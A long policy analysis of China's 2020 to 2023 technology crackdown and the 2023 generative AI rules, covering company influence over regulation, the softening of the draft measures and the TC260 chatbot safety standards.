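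Technology companies and their founders also pledged large donations in 2021. Tencent promised about $7.7 billion for social and environmental projects, and its founder, Pony Ma, pledged $2 billion of his own shares. Meituan's founder, Wang Xing, promised shares worth $2.27 billion in June, while the market regulator was investigating his company. The regulator still fined Meituan in October.

Cooperation may have reduced the fines. The antitrust law allowed up to 10 percent of a year's sales, and Alibaba paid 4 percent. Its shares rose about 7 percent after the announcement because investors had feared something worse. But there is no example of a company that refused to cooperate and paid more for the same offence, so nobody can say how much the apologies reduced the fines, if at all.

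The central bank ordered Ant to put all its financial businesses into a holding company, open its payments app to competitors and separate payments from lending. According to *Chinese billionaire Jack Ma cedes control of fintech giant Ant Group* (Chen, 2023), Ma lost control of the company in January 2023, when Ant gave independent voting rights to ten people, including Ma, other managers and staff. He kept about 6.2 percent of the votes. The party chief of Hangzhou, where Ant has its headquarters, then praised the company for following the party's leadership and told local departments to solve its problems.

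On 7 July 2023 financial regulators fined Ant 7.12 billion yuan ($984 million) for violations that included breaking consumer protection and anti-money-laundering rules. Ant had earned 9.6 billion yuan in a single recent quarter (Chen and Liu 2023, *Ant Group gets ‘very manageable’ $984 million fine*). The restructuring cost it much more. Investors had valued Ant at $280 billion before the halted share sale, but by 2023 it was worth a fraction of that because the new rules made it more like a bank than a technology company. Regulators fined Tencent 2.99 billion yuan on the same day. Its executives had said repeatedly that their financial business complied with the law and that they were in constant contact with the government.

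### Zhang's account of the swings

Zhang's book *High Wire* (2024) expands her explanation of the crackdown. She describes a system with China's leaders at the top, followed by regulators, companies and the public. The leaders have great power but little specialised knowledge, so they depend on regulators to tell them what is going wrong, while regulators depend on the leaders for their careers. Zhang uses the terms hierarchy, volatility and fragility to describe how this system behaves.

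In *How China Regulates Tech*, an interview by Hendrix (2024), Zhang explains how these features produce a cycle. When the leaders support an industry, regulators avoid slowing it down and are reluctant to report problems, which grow until a crisis reaches the top. The leaders then signal that they want action, and regulators compete to prove their loyalty by doing too much. Little restrains the regulators, because companies rarely challenge them in court. News of the damage also takes time to reach the leaders, who eventually reverse course just as suddenly. Zhang sees the same pattern in China's response to Covid-19, which went from early inaction in Wuhan to severe lockdowns and then their abrupt end.

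Lobbying helped prolong the lax stage. The best example is the E-Commerce Law of 2018. The agencies that wrote the first draft emphasised regulation over development. Internet companies lobbied against it and funded academic projects and conferences to win scholars' support. Alibaba and Tencent also sent reports through informal channels to Xi and then-premier Li Keqiang, who endorsed the view that the law should help the industry develop. The final law dropped or greatly weakened many of the stricter duties on platforms. This comes close to proof of influence, because the companies made their argument before the decision and the leaders accepted it.

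Drafting the Cybersecurity Law took one year instead of five, and outsiders had only a formal chance to comment, because the leadership considered internet security essential to national security and wanted the law quickly. The companies were much the same in both cases, but the leaders saw the subjects differently.

Zhang's model explains why long periods of tolerance can end so abruptly, but it cannot predict when they will. The State Council was still recommending a "tolerant and cautious" approach to platforms in May 2020, five months before Ma's speech. The model also does not show how much of the laxity companies cause and how much comes from leaders who wanted growth anyway.

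She has since put more weight on what the state gains from private companies. In *The Platform State*, a 2026 Sinica podcast, she and the management scholar Alex Yang compare the Chinese government to a platform company because it sets standards, attracts many private firms and lets them compete. In this view, the state needs a strong private industry but can replace almost any company in it.

### Other explanations for the crackdown

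The central bank had been working on stricter rules for two years when Ant's share sale was halted, so Ant would probably have faced most of them whatever Ma said. This record supports *Jack Ma's stalled IPO is about more than Beijing saving face* (Chandler and McGregor, 2020), which within days disputed the many early reports that presented the halt as punishment for an insult. Ma's speech did affect the timing, because it angered senior officials and gave regulators a reason to take the dispute to top leaders.

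Regulators also faced a real financial risk. Around 2015, websites that matched lenders with borrowers had grown with almost no supervision. One of them, Ezubao, was a fraud that cost more than 900,000 people almost 50 billion yuan, and victims protested in 34 cities. Ant was far larger than Ezubao and carried little of the risk on its own loans. Investors valued it as a technology company, at about four times what they would have paid for a financial one. Zhang considers the financial risk the main reason for stopping the sale, and doubts that the government wanted to bring down a national champion.

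A second explanation is political control. Financial risk does not explain why the campaign spread to shopping, taxis and games. Huang (2021), in *China President Xi Jinping singles out ‘platform’ companies*, reported that on 15 March 2021 Xi chaired a party meeting on platform companies and ordered regulators to tighten oversight of those that had amassed data and market power. Some later changes had little to do with finance or competition, such as golden shares in the companies' subsidiaries, which gave officials more say over content.

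Others connect the crackdown with "common prosperity", Xi's programme for reducing inequality. Zhang's *High Wire* traces many seemingly random policies to a desire to combat inequality, in a passage quoted in her Project Syndicate interview (also published by The Strategist as *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*). This explanation fits the tutoring ban, the donations and the pressure on platforms to treat merchants and drivers better. But Xi's main push for common prosperity came in August 2021, after the Ant, Alibaba and Didi cases had begun, so it explains how the campaign developed better than how it started.

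Competition among agencies helps explain the speed of the crackdown. The securities regulator had rushed Ant's listing through because it would boost a new technology exchange in Shanghai, while the central bank was trying to restrain the company. Once the leaders sided with the central bank, other agencies used the campaign to gain power. In January 2021 the central bank published draft rules that mentioned breaking up payment companies, although it had no authority to enforce the antitrust law, which did not allow break-ups for abuse of dominance. The market regulator's antitrust bureau rose in rank and planned to grow from about 40 officials to 150 within five years. The CAC gained the power to review foreign listings by companies with large amounts of data.

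These rivalries had once helped companies find a friendly ministry, but they worked against the companies during the crackdown, when officials had more to gain by being strict.

### The drive against ties between officials and business

Chinese technology companies had often protected themselves by letting well-connected people, including managers of state funds and relatives of senior leaders, invest early. These investors stood to lose money if regulators acted harshly. In 2014 an analyst quoted by the New York Times said it would take "a seismic effort" to topple Alibaba because it had so many allies in different ministries. This protection became a liability in 2020, when a government investigation into Ant's complicated ownership found politically connected investors among its shareholders. Their involvement was reportedly one of the reasons the leadership stopped Ant's share sale.

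The party then targeted officials who had become too close to business. On 21 August 2021 its discipline commission announced an investigation of Zhou Jiangyong, the party secretary of Hangzhou, where Alibaba is based. Within days the city told almost 25,000 officials to check their dealings with companies for conflicts of interest. In January 2022 a state television documentary alleged that companies had paid Zhou's brother in return for favours. The Financial Times reported that Ant had invested in the brother's payments business. The party expelled Zhou that month and accused him of colluding with capital. In July 2023 a court gave him a suspended death sentence for taking bribes worth about 182 million yuan.

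Zhou's case was also part of a national policy. In January 2022 the discipline commission promised to punish the corruption behind platform monopolies and to cut the links between power and capital. Companies including Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance, Didi and Meituan had been hiring former regulators, partly to learn what the regulators' old agencies were planning.

The campaign made private lobbying riskier for companies and officials, since officials had to worry that a favour to a company might later look like collusion. Official routes such as written comments and standards committees stayed open, and the campaign probably pushed companies towards them. These routes are safer, but they work better for changing a policy's details than for stopping it. The campaign may also have hidden some of the remaining influence, because people had more reason to keep private contacts secret.

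### The retreat

The companies lost more in market value than they paid in fines. Alibaba lost more than 75 percent of its market value during the crackdown, and by July 2023 its loss since Ant's halted IPO exceeded $600 billion, over 200 times its antitrust fine. Estimates for the whole industry depend on the dates and companies included. Project Syndicate, in the interview carried by The Strategist, puts the cost at more than $1 trillion. *China Scrambles for Firmer Economic Policy Ground* (Levine and Li 2022) gives a loss of $2.1 trillion between the peak in early 2021 and March 2022.

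In the first half of March 2022, the Shanghai index fell more than 12 percent and a Hong Kong index of large Chinese companies fell 24 percent. On 16 March, Liu He called an urgent meeting of the same financial committee that had cleared the way for action against Ant. According to Xinhua's *State Council committee stresses economic, financial stability* (2022), the committee told regulators to finish their work on the large platforms "as soon as possible" through "standard, transparent, and predictable regulation". It also required agencies to coordinate with financial regulators before adopting any policy that could strongly affect the capital market. A Hong Kong index of technology shares rose about 20 percent that afternoon.

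More signals followed, though the penalties took another sixteen months to end:

- On 17 May 2022 Liu told the heads of large private companies that the government would support digital platforms and their share sales at home and abroad. Caixin's *China’s Vice Premier Vows Support for Digital Platforms* (2022) quotes him calling entrepreneurs "the most important innovators".
- On 7 January 2023 Guo Shuqing, the central bank's party secretary, said the work on the financial businesses of 14 platform companies was "basically complete", according to Central Banking's *Crackdown on internet firms is ‘basically done’*.
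- On 7 July 2023, the day of the Ant and Tencent fines, the securities regulator said its focus had moved to "normalised supervision", as Hong Kong Free Press reported in *China's Ant Group fined almost US$1 billion* (2023).

In March 2022, China's leaders faced several problems besides falling share prices. Russia had invaded Ukraine, Covid-19 was spreading in several Chinese cities, property developers were in trouble, and American regulators were threatening to remove Chinese companies from US exchanges. Levine and Li cite reports that the leadership had expected its policies to hurt some industries but was surprised by how quickly the economy slowed. The leadership had also set a growth target of 5.5 percent for the year, and a party congress was due in the autumn.

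Some observers doubted that it was a retreat. *Liu He signals desire for stability*, in the Chinese politics newsletter Sinocism, interpreted the March statement to mean that the regulations would stay and officials would carry them out better. That was largely right about the rules, as Ant did not get its old business model back and the agencies kept their new powers. In July 2023 Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, described the outcome for financial technology as "the permanent installation of a much higher regulatory barrier". But the series of sudden investigations and announcements that had frightened investors did end.

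### Whether companies still had influence

The leadership can clearly override any single company when it considers a matter important enough. Ma was rich, famous and well connected, but he could not save Ant's share sale, even though other parts of the government supported it. Alibaba and Tencent had also refused in 2019 to hand consumer loan data to the central bank, saying customers had not consented. By 2021 Ant was negotiating over a credit-scoring company in which state-owned firms would share control of its data. These events can be read as evidence that Chinese companies have no influence over policy.

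But companies may have won concessions even at the height of the campaign. In November 2020 the market regulator published draft antitrust guidelines for platforms. The draft would have let officials skip defining a company's market in difficult cases, which is often the hardest part of proving that the company dominates it. It also suggested that officials could treat a platform's data as an essential facility, meaning something rivals need to compete. The final version of February 2021 dropped both provisions and gave companies more ways to justify their conduct. Zhang thinks the companies appear to have fended off the provisions, but she does not trace the changes to a particular request, and lawyers or other agencies could also have objected. The changes did not protect Alibaba from the case the leadership wanted, and the regulator fined the company two months later.

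The retreat is better evidence that the companies' economic importance influenced policy than that their lobbying did. The companies wanted the campaign to end, but the share sell-off and officials' concern about growth are enough to explain why it did. No company had to persuade Liu that a 24 percent fall in two weeks was a problem. The order to consult financial regulators before making market-moving policy also meant officials would consider share prices earlier, whether or not companies complained.

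Economic importance did not protect every industry. Tutoring companies employed huge numbers of people and had foreign investors, but the leadership let most of their business disappear because it thought the country would be better off without it. AI companies were in a much stronger position by 2023. Sheehan reports that after ChatGPT appeared, the gap with the United States alarmed China's leaders and made them reconsider how to balance controlling and encouraging technology companies. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang adds that a weak economy in 2023 made strict regulation harder to sustain, and that this partly explains the state's leniency towards AI.

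### Jack Ma's return and the meeting of February 2025

After the halted sale, Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months, until he spoke to rural teachers by video in January 2021. He later spent long periods abroad. He returned to mainland China in March 2023, and Bloomberg reported that the government had persuaded him to come back to show its support for private business. His return was useful to the state because so many people had seen his absence as a sign that it was hostile to business.

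On 17 February 2025 Xi met private entrepreneurs in Beijing, and state television showed him shaking hands with Jack Ma. The guests also included Pony Ma of Tencent, Ren Zhengfei of Huawei and Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, whose latest model had attracted worldwide attention a few weeks earlier. Xi told them that private companies' difficulties were temporary and that it was a good time for them to show what they could do. Jack Ma was not among the six entrepreneurs who gave speeches, most of whom came from companies that make products such as chips, cars, phones and robots.

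The meeting showed that Ma was politically acceptable again and that Xi wanted private companies to invest. It also let a few founders speak directly to Xi, who is at the top of the hierarchy Zhang describes, where information from below often arrives late. But there is no public evidence that any of them asked for a change to an AI rule or got one. China adopted a law to promote the private economy in April 2025, but the government had published a draft in October 2024, months before the meeting.

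In November 2018, two years before the crackdown began, Xi had also held a friendly meeting with entrepreneurs, where he called private business people "our own people".

Ma has since regained some influence inside Alibaba. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that he was more involved in the company than he had been for years, including in its plans for AI, although he held no executive post.

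## April to July 2023: the generative AI rules are softened

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, five days after the CAC signed its rule on synthetic media. By February 2023 Chinese authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT through their apps, according to a Nikkei Asia report that Zhang cites. Chinese companies were hurrying to build their own chatbots, and Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March.

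On 11 April the CAC, acting alone, published draft rules on generative AI for public comment until 10 May. On 10 July it and six other agencies signed a revised version, which they published three days later as the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The rules took effect on 15 August. In *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (2025), Fujio Kawashima of Kobe University calls the revision a sudden turn from a draft built around control to a text that took more account of innovation.

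### The concessions to companies

Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, provide the Chinese draft with an English translation, and the government's gazette printed the final text. These are the main changes that made life easier for companies or altered what they owe regulators:

| Subject | Draft of April 2023 | Final text of July 2023 |
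|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public in China (Article 2) | Providing generative AI services to the public in China, with an exemption for organisations that develop or use the technology without doing so (Article 2) |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate, and providers must take measures to prevent false information (Article 4) | Providers must take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make content more accurate and reliable (Article 4) |
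| Training data | Providers must be able to guarantee that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse (Article 7) | Providers must take effective measures to improve the data in these respects (Article 7) |
| Banned content that a model has produced | Providers must prevent a repeat within three months, by retraining the model or similar means (Article 15) | Providers must correct the problem by retraining or similar means, with no deadline (Article 14) |
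| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Every service for the public, before launch (Article 6) | Services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people (Article 17) |
| Users' identity | Providers must require real names (Article 9) | No such duty |
| Users' data | Providers may not profile users or pass on what they type, unless other laws allow it (Article 11) | No ban on profiling, and a ban only on passing on data illegally (Article 11) |
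| Overuse | Providers must guard against any user's excessive reliance or addiction (Article 10) | The duty covers only minors (Article 10) |
| Information for officials | Descriptions of training data, human labelling, algorithms and technical systems (Article 17) | Explanations during inspections, plus "necessary" technical and data support (Article 19) |
| Penalties | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty (Article 20) | No fines of its own, though other laws still apply (Article 21) |

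The changes on accuracy probably mattered most to companies building chatbots. Language models sometimes present false information as fact, a fault known as hallucination. Under the draft, a provider whose chatbot invented a single court case could have been in breach. Under the final text, the provider must work towards accuracy but need not guarantee it. Sun and Zeng, legal researchers in New York and Hong Kong, describe this as a move from a duty to achieve a result to a duty to act in their comparison of the two versions, *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. The change to the training data rules follows the same logic, since companies collect much of this data from the open internet and cannot check it line by line.

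The Chinese text of the draft already applied only to products used to serve the public in China, so the final rules narrowed the scope less than many accounts suggest. A widely circulated English translation obscured this limit, as Sun and Zeng noted in June in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* still treats the words "to the public" as an addition, and Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, likewise write that the draft reached beyond public services.

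The draft left two points unclear. It mentioned "developing" products, so companies could not be sure whether the rules covered models still in the laboratory. It also did not specify whether a chatbot bought for a firm's own staff counted as a public service. The July version settled both points in the companies' favour. Han Kun, a Chinese law firm that analysed the rules for its clients, wrote in *平衡与发展* (2023) that the exemption greatly lightened the burden on developers and reassured firms that wanted to use AI internally. Sun and Zeng report that an expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account also supported companies supplying the technology to one another. That mattered to Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, which sell AI to other businesses through their cloud services.

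The change to retraining was also limited. The draft already allowed "such methods as" retraining, and the final text still lists retraining as a remedy, so the main concession was dropping the deadline. This helped companies because training a large model is expensive. The China Project points out that a fixed deadline would have forced them to retrain outside their normal development cycle and also keep old versions up to date. This would have been particularly hard for developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

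Limiting security assessments helped specialised services more than the biggest chatbots. The provider of a furniture-design tool can argue that the tool will not sway public opinion, but that argument is hard to make for a general chatbot with millions of users. By 4 September eleven companies had reportedly completed their filings and received approval to serve the public. Sun and Zeng could not tell whether the rules had required all of them to file or some had done so as a precaution.

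The CAC had already made two of these concessions, narrowing the filing duty and dropping the fines, when it revised its synthetic media rule in 2022. It signed that rule before ChatGPT came out, so both changes can be explained without a new attitude towards AI. The agency may draft broadly and then bring the text into line with its other rules. Han Kun's commentary makes this point about the security assessments. The fines were also too small to worry a large company.

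The final text adds several provisions to promote the industry. Article 3 gives development and security equal weight and promises "tolerant and prudent" supervision that varies with the type and level of a service. Article 5 encourages new uses of AI and cooperation among companies, universities and industry bodies. Article 6 supports domestic algorithms and chips, shared computing power, and public collections of training data. Shared computing power was useful to companies that American export controls had cut off from the best chips, and public data was useful because they had less Chinese text to train on than their rivals had English text. But none of these articles provides funding or gives companies enforceable rights.

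The rules' wording does not point to company influence either. Tencent had asked for a tolerant and prudent approach to synthetic media in 2020, but the State Council was using almost the same phrase about internet platforms that year. Han Kun suggests that supervising AI by category and level may have come from the European Union's draft AI Act, while The China Project traces it to local rules in Shenzhen.

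### What became stricter

The revision also placed new duties on the companies that gained from it. A provider that finds illegal content must now report it to the authorities. If a user breaks the law with the service, the provider must also keep records and report it. The draft required the provider to suspend or end the service in such cases, but it may now respond with a warning or a restriction instead. Developers must use lawful data and lawful foundation models, the large general models on which others build products. They must also check the quality of human labelling and train the labellers to respect the law.

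The agencies kept the draft's political limits on content and added to them. The draft required output to reflect "socialist core values" and banned subversion, separatism and false information. The final text also banned content that endangers national security and interests or damages the country's image. But it removed a vague ban on anything that might disturb economic or social order, and it narrowed the ban on false information to false and harmful information that the law prohibits. Users as well as providers must now obey these limits.

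Under Article 20, if a service from abroad breaks Chinese rules, the CAC is to have other agencies take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking it. Sun and Zeng present this as extending the rules to foreign companies, though in June they had read the draft as already covering any service that the public in China could use. Only the means of enforcement was new. Some foreign companies had refused Chinese customers, but people got round this by buying ChatGPT accounts on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site.

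Stricter action against foreign chatbots did little harm to Baidu or Alibaba, because it kept competitors out. But Han Kun warned that a Chinese company that built a foreign model into its own public product would itself have to comply and could face penalties. In the summer of 2023, Apple also had to remove about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. Zhang lists this removal among the enforcement actions that followed ChatGPT's release.

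### Article 19 and official inspections

Article 19 of the Interim Measures authorises the responsible agencies to inspect generative AI services and obliges providers to cooperate. When asked, a provider must explain the sources, size and types of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work. It must also give the "necessary" technical, data and other support. Everyone who takes part in an assessment or inspection must keep state secrets, commercial secrets and personal information confidential.

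Article 17 of the April draft contained a related duty, but for a different purpose. Providers would have had to give the CAC or other departments, when required, information that might affect users' trust or choices. The list included the quality of the training data and the provider's "technological systems". In July the agencies shortened the list, tied the duty to inspections and added the duty to provide support.

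Sun and Zeng think the new article obliges companies to hand over the actual training data and algorithms, where the draft asked only for descriptions. The Chinese wording is less definite, because the verb for data and algorithms means "explain", and companies must provide only "necessary" data support. An official could use that phrase to ask for a dataset, and a company could answer that a sample or a demonstration was enough. The article does not mention model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. It also does not specify how much notice inspectors must give or which premises they may enter.

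Companies had an interest in the confidentiality clause, which the April draft lacked. But there is no published request for it from 2023, and the CAC's recommendation rule already required companies to support inspectors and protected commercial secrets. The drafters could have copied both provisions from that rule without any company asking.

### Who commented, and what they wanted

Sun and Zeng name six companies among those whose feedback appears to have affected the final version: Baidu, the phone maker Xiaomi, and the facial recognition specialists SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk. They also mention legal experts and research institutes affiliated with MIIT. Their list is not complete, so companies missing from it, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, may also have commented. The evidence includes public statements on the draft, but Sun and Zeng quote no company's submission.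 They write only that several changes "appear attributable" to feedback, without saying which company asked for which change.

The views of lawyers and scholars are better documented. *Highlights of the Draft Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Duan, Cai and Zou, 2023), written for clients of the law firm Han Kun, explains which duties in the draft would be hard to meet. Because Han Kun advises businesses, its analysis is a reasonable guide to what they disliked, though the firm does not speak for any of the six companies. Sun and Zeng's June article reports a proposal by seven Chinese scholars and objections from people in the industry.

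| Published criticism | Who made it | Result in July |
|---|---|---|
| Models cannot avoid some false output, so a strict duty of accuracy is onerous | Duan and colleagues | The agencies asked for effective measures instead |
| Companies cannot ensure that all training data are true and accurate | Duan and colleagues; industry representatives and lawyers, according to Sun and Zeng | The agencies asked for effective measures instead |
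| Retraining within three months may not be feasible | Duan and colleagues | The deadline went, but retraining stayed as a remedy |
| Security assessments should cover only services that can sway opinion or mobilise people | Seven scholars, according to Sun and Zeng | The agencies adopted this |
| Providers should not always answer for what users make a model produce | Duan and colleagues | Providers still count as producers of the content |
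| Strict copyright limits may reduce the quality and variety of training data | Duan and colleagues, reporting a wider argument | The ban on infringing copyright stayed |

The closest match is the scholars' proposal on security assessments, since the final text does almost exactly what they suggested. But the CAC had already made the same change once, in the synthetic media rule. The other successful criticisms are about duties that almost any engineer would have questioned. None has the unusual, traceable wording that made Tencent's "deep synthesis" such good evidence.

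The two defeats concern liability for illegal output and for training on copyrighted work. Duan and colleagues doubted that it was fair to hold providers responsible in every case, since users can trick a model into producing illegal material. The July text replaced the draft's new and undefined term, "generated content producer", with one from the CAC's 2019 rule on online content. This made the duty somewhat clearer but left it with the provider. Providers must now sign agreements with registered users that set out each side's rights and duties, but Sun and Zeng think these cannot shift all the liability. The agencies also kept the ban on copyright infringement and avoided defining what counts as infringement when a company trains a model on protected work. Zhang interprets this as leaving the details to courts and later rules. That gave companies some time, but not the exemption they would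 have liked.

The CAC also kept the duty to label generated images and video. There is no public record of anyone asking it to drop the political content rules, and it would have been unwise for a company to ask. The failed requests therefore don't include everything companies disliked.

### Other ministries, the economy and impossible duties

MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security had co-signed both of the CAC's earlier main AI rules. The NDRC, the state planning agency, joined them for the first time on the final text in July 2023, along with the education and science ministries and the broadcasting regulator. The NDRC's signature was the first public sign of the coordinating role that the leadership apparently gave it after ChatGPT's release. The agencies also cited a law on scientific and technological progress, for which the science ministry is mainly responsible, as a legal basis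 alongside the cybersecurity, data and personal information laws that the CAC had cited in April.

The list of issuers puts the NDRC and the science ministry above MIIT and the police, which is the order the State Council usually uses for its departments. The order therefore does not show who did the drafting, although The China Project finds it significant. The departments' inclusion matters more than their order, because Article 16 gives each one authority over generative AI within its own field. The draft had put the CAC first and left the rest as unnamed "relevant" departments. The CAC still ran the algorithm registry and kept the power to act against foreign services.

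Zhang treats the NDRC, MIIT and the science ministry as a counterweight to the CAC. All three had programmes to promote AI, and she thinks the final version looks like a compromise "after intense negotiations". She infers this from the agencies' missions and from the changes in the text. No official who took part has described the negotiations in public.

Companies may also have influenced the change through the ministries, since the two worked closely together. CAICT, the think tank under MIIT, introduced standards for assessing generative AI products in the first half of 2023, and more than 40 organisations helped draft them, including Baidu, SenseTime, Xiaomi and NetEase. A company could explain its problems to CAICT and leave MIIT to raise them with the CAC. The change would then appear to come from MIIT overcoming the CAC's position, even if a company had prompted it.

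The top leadership was also reconsidering the balance between control and growth. On 28 April 2023, during the consultation, the Politburo called for attention to the development of artificial general intelligence and also mentioned its risks, according to the official summary of its meeting. CAC officials would then have had good reason to soften their draft, whatever comments they had received. In May, Beijing's city government published a plan to pool computing power and open up public data for AI developers.

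Weak growth also encouraged the government to soften the rules. Youth unemployment passed 20 percent in June, and investors were still nervous after the crackdown. This helps to explain why the government wanted to sound friendly to technology companies. It cannot explain why the CAC dropped one duty and kept another, because details such as whether the duty to prevent addiction covered adults did not affect young people's job prospects.

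Scholars argued for AI development in terms that suited the party. According to Zou and Zhang, the law professor Wang Liming argued that falling behind in technology was the greatest danger China faced. Zhang quotes another legal scholar as saying, the day after publication, that "the failure to develop AI is the biggest threat to our national security". Critics of the draft could use this argument to ask for lighter rules in the name of security, which was the CAC's own concern. The argument also suited the companies, but the scholars may have reached it on their own.

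The simplest explanation, that companies could not technically comply, accounts for only some of the softened clauses. No developer could guarantee true output, so a regulator who insisted on it would have had to ban every chatbot or ignore its own rule. Once the CAC understood this, it had to change the wording. It may have learned about the problem from Baidu's engineers, from university researchers or from reading about ChatGPT's mistakes. If the company engineers' explanation was decisive, that would count as influence through expertise, but hallucination was so widely known by the spring of 2023 that the CAC would probably have found out without them. Technical limits do not explain why the agencies removed the ban on profiling, which companies could easily have obeyed.

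### Thirteen days in May

According to the gazette notice, the CAC approved the measures at an internal meeting on 23 May, thirteen days after comments closed and almost seven weeks before the seven agencies signed them. The notice also records that the other six agencies agreed, but not when they did so or whether anyone changed the text after the meeting.

If the text approved in May was already close to the final one, the CAC made its main concessions during the consultation or within two weeks of it. Comments may have influenced those concessions, since officials could have revised the draft as objections arrived. But the CAC could also have received a signal from above in late April and used the consultation to carry out a decision already taken. The short interval would make a long struggle between ministries after the consultation less likely, although they could have bargained before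 23 May. If the important changes came in June or early July, the other agencies were probably more responsible for them.

*China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* (Jia and Wang, 2023) connects the friendlier rules with a meeting on 12 July at which Premier Li Qiang encouraged the leading internet companies, and with the NDRC's endorsement of several of their technology projects. Both came after the agencies had signed the rules, so nothing the companies told Li at the meeting can have changed the text. The two events do show how the government wanted to treat the industry that month.

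A change may also match a request by coincidence. In their article of 23 June, a month after the CAC's meeting, Sun and Zeng asked whether the rules would cover a service licensed to one company for internal use. The July text excluded such services. Unless the agencies added the exemption after the meeting, someone else must have raised the question first or the CAC must have thought of it unprompted.

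### Lenient for whom?

Zhang offers the fullest argument that the state softened the rules for its own purposes. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* starts from the American legal scholar Richard McAdams's theory that laws can affect behaviour without punishment, by giving people information and helping them coordinate. She thinks this happens often in China, where officials and judges have wide discretion and watch closely for changes in policy. In her account, when the CAC published a strict draft and seven agencies then issued a milder text, investors learned that the supporters of AI development had gained the upper hand, and regulators and courts learned that they should treat the industry leniently.

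On this view, a formal rule is a more convincing signal than a speech because several agencies with different interests have to agree to it. The word "interim" in the title weakens the signal by reminding companies that the agencies may replace the rules. Zhang also finds that the measures mostly repeat duties from existing laws and offer the public little new protection.

The state had its own reasons to be lenient. It invests in AI companies, supplies some of them with data and buys their products, such as facial recognition. It also wanted to catch up with the United States and revive the economy. Zhang expects lighter rules to give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones, at the risk that regulators will notice serious dangers too late. She made part of this argument in Nikkei Asia on 18 May 2023, under a headline to the effect that China had too much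 invested in AI to smother its development. The CAC approved the text five days later, so she was not explaining a result she already knew.

Sun and Zeng give more weight to outside feedback. They say private and public input significantly shaped the final measures, and suggest that industry and legal experts may have prompted even the new articles promoting AI. They also allow that government industrial policy and planned standards may have had an influence. Zou and Zhang also connect the narrower scope and lighter duties with feedback from several kinds of consultation participants. In each case, the evidence is mainly that critics objected and the text then changed.

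The two explanations overlap. Zeng was a research assistant on Zhang's paper, and Zhang writes that both government departments and industry took part in deliberating on the rules. A government that wants to be lenient still has to find out which clauses are harmful, and companies are well placed to tell it. The state's interest in AI better explains why the CAC was willing to give way in 2023. Outside criticism probably helped it choose which duties to relax, since they were largely the ones critics had called unworkable. Nobody has shown that the companies' comments were indispensable to that choice, because lawyers and scholars were making the same criticisms.

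The text that the CAC approved on 23 May would show whether the concessions came before or after the other agencies agreed. The companies' submissions would show whether any of the new wording came from them. Interviews with the drafters, like those Sheehan held about the clause on delivery workers, would also help.

The best evidence of company influence would be a change that helped companies but did little for the state's own aims, and the end of the profiling ban is the best candidate. Profiling helps companies personalise their services and sell advertising, and China did not need it to keep up with OpenAI. But no published request for this change has come to light, and Han Kun offers another explanation, that revising the article brought the rules closer to the Personal Information Protection Law, which lets companies use personal data if people consent.

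## Late 2023 to 2026: standards, withdrawn drafts and chatbot companions

The Interim Measures required providers to keep chatbots within "socialist core values" and to improve their training data, but they did not specify how to test for either. The CAC left that to its standards committee, TC260. Drafting began in June 2023, a month before the agencies signed the measures, according to *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?*, published in the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs (2024). TC260 published a draft in October 2023 and a finished technical document in February 2024. The government then turned the document into a national standard, which took effect on 1 November 2025.

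The national standard is officially voluntary, but a company that wants to register a chatbot has to submit a safety assessment, which officials judge against TC260's requirements.

### Companies help write the tests

Companies formally took part in drafting the standards. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) names 35 organisations as drafters, 17 of them companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, Ant Group, SenseTime, Zhipu and MiniMax. The others are mostly universities and state bodies, among them a research institute of the police ministry. The Standardization Administration of China's national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), lists 41 drafters, 23 of them companies. DeepSeek and the games company NetEase had joined, while Zhipu and SenseTime were no longer listed. Tencent and ByteDance are on neither list,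 although they could still submit comments.

The 2024 document defines 31 risks, from inciting subversion to discrimination and copyright infringement. A piece of training data or a chatbot's answer passes if it contains none of them. Companies have to run these tests:

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96 percent pass |
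| Training data, checked with keywords and software | 10 percent of all the data | At least 98 percent pass |
| The model's answers, checked by hand, by keyword and by software in turn | 1,000 questions each time, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90 percent pass |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | The model refuses at least 95 percent |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | The model refuses no more than 5 percent |

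The last test prevents a developer from passing by making its chatbot refuse all political questions, since the test questions must cover China's political system, history and ethnic groups. The 90 percent threshold is fairly lenient. The Interim Measures ban subversive content outright, but a model can pass the test even if 100 of its 1,000 sampled answers contain one of the 31 risks.

Companies also control much of the testing. They write the question banks and can carry out the assessment themselves, though their legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legality must sign it. If a model fails a requirement, the company can explain what it has tried and how it plans to comply later. The October 2023 draft excused companies only if they could prove that another method was equally safe.

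TC260 loosened several other requirements between October and February. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) prohibited "erroneous content" in a model's output, three months after the agencies removed a similar duty from the Interim Measures. The February version requires only technical measures to reduce errors. TC260 also dropped a daily limit on how many conversations children could have with a chatbot, and a duty to blacklist any data source with more than 5 percent illegal or unhealthy content. Companies are still barred from training on such a source.

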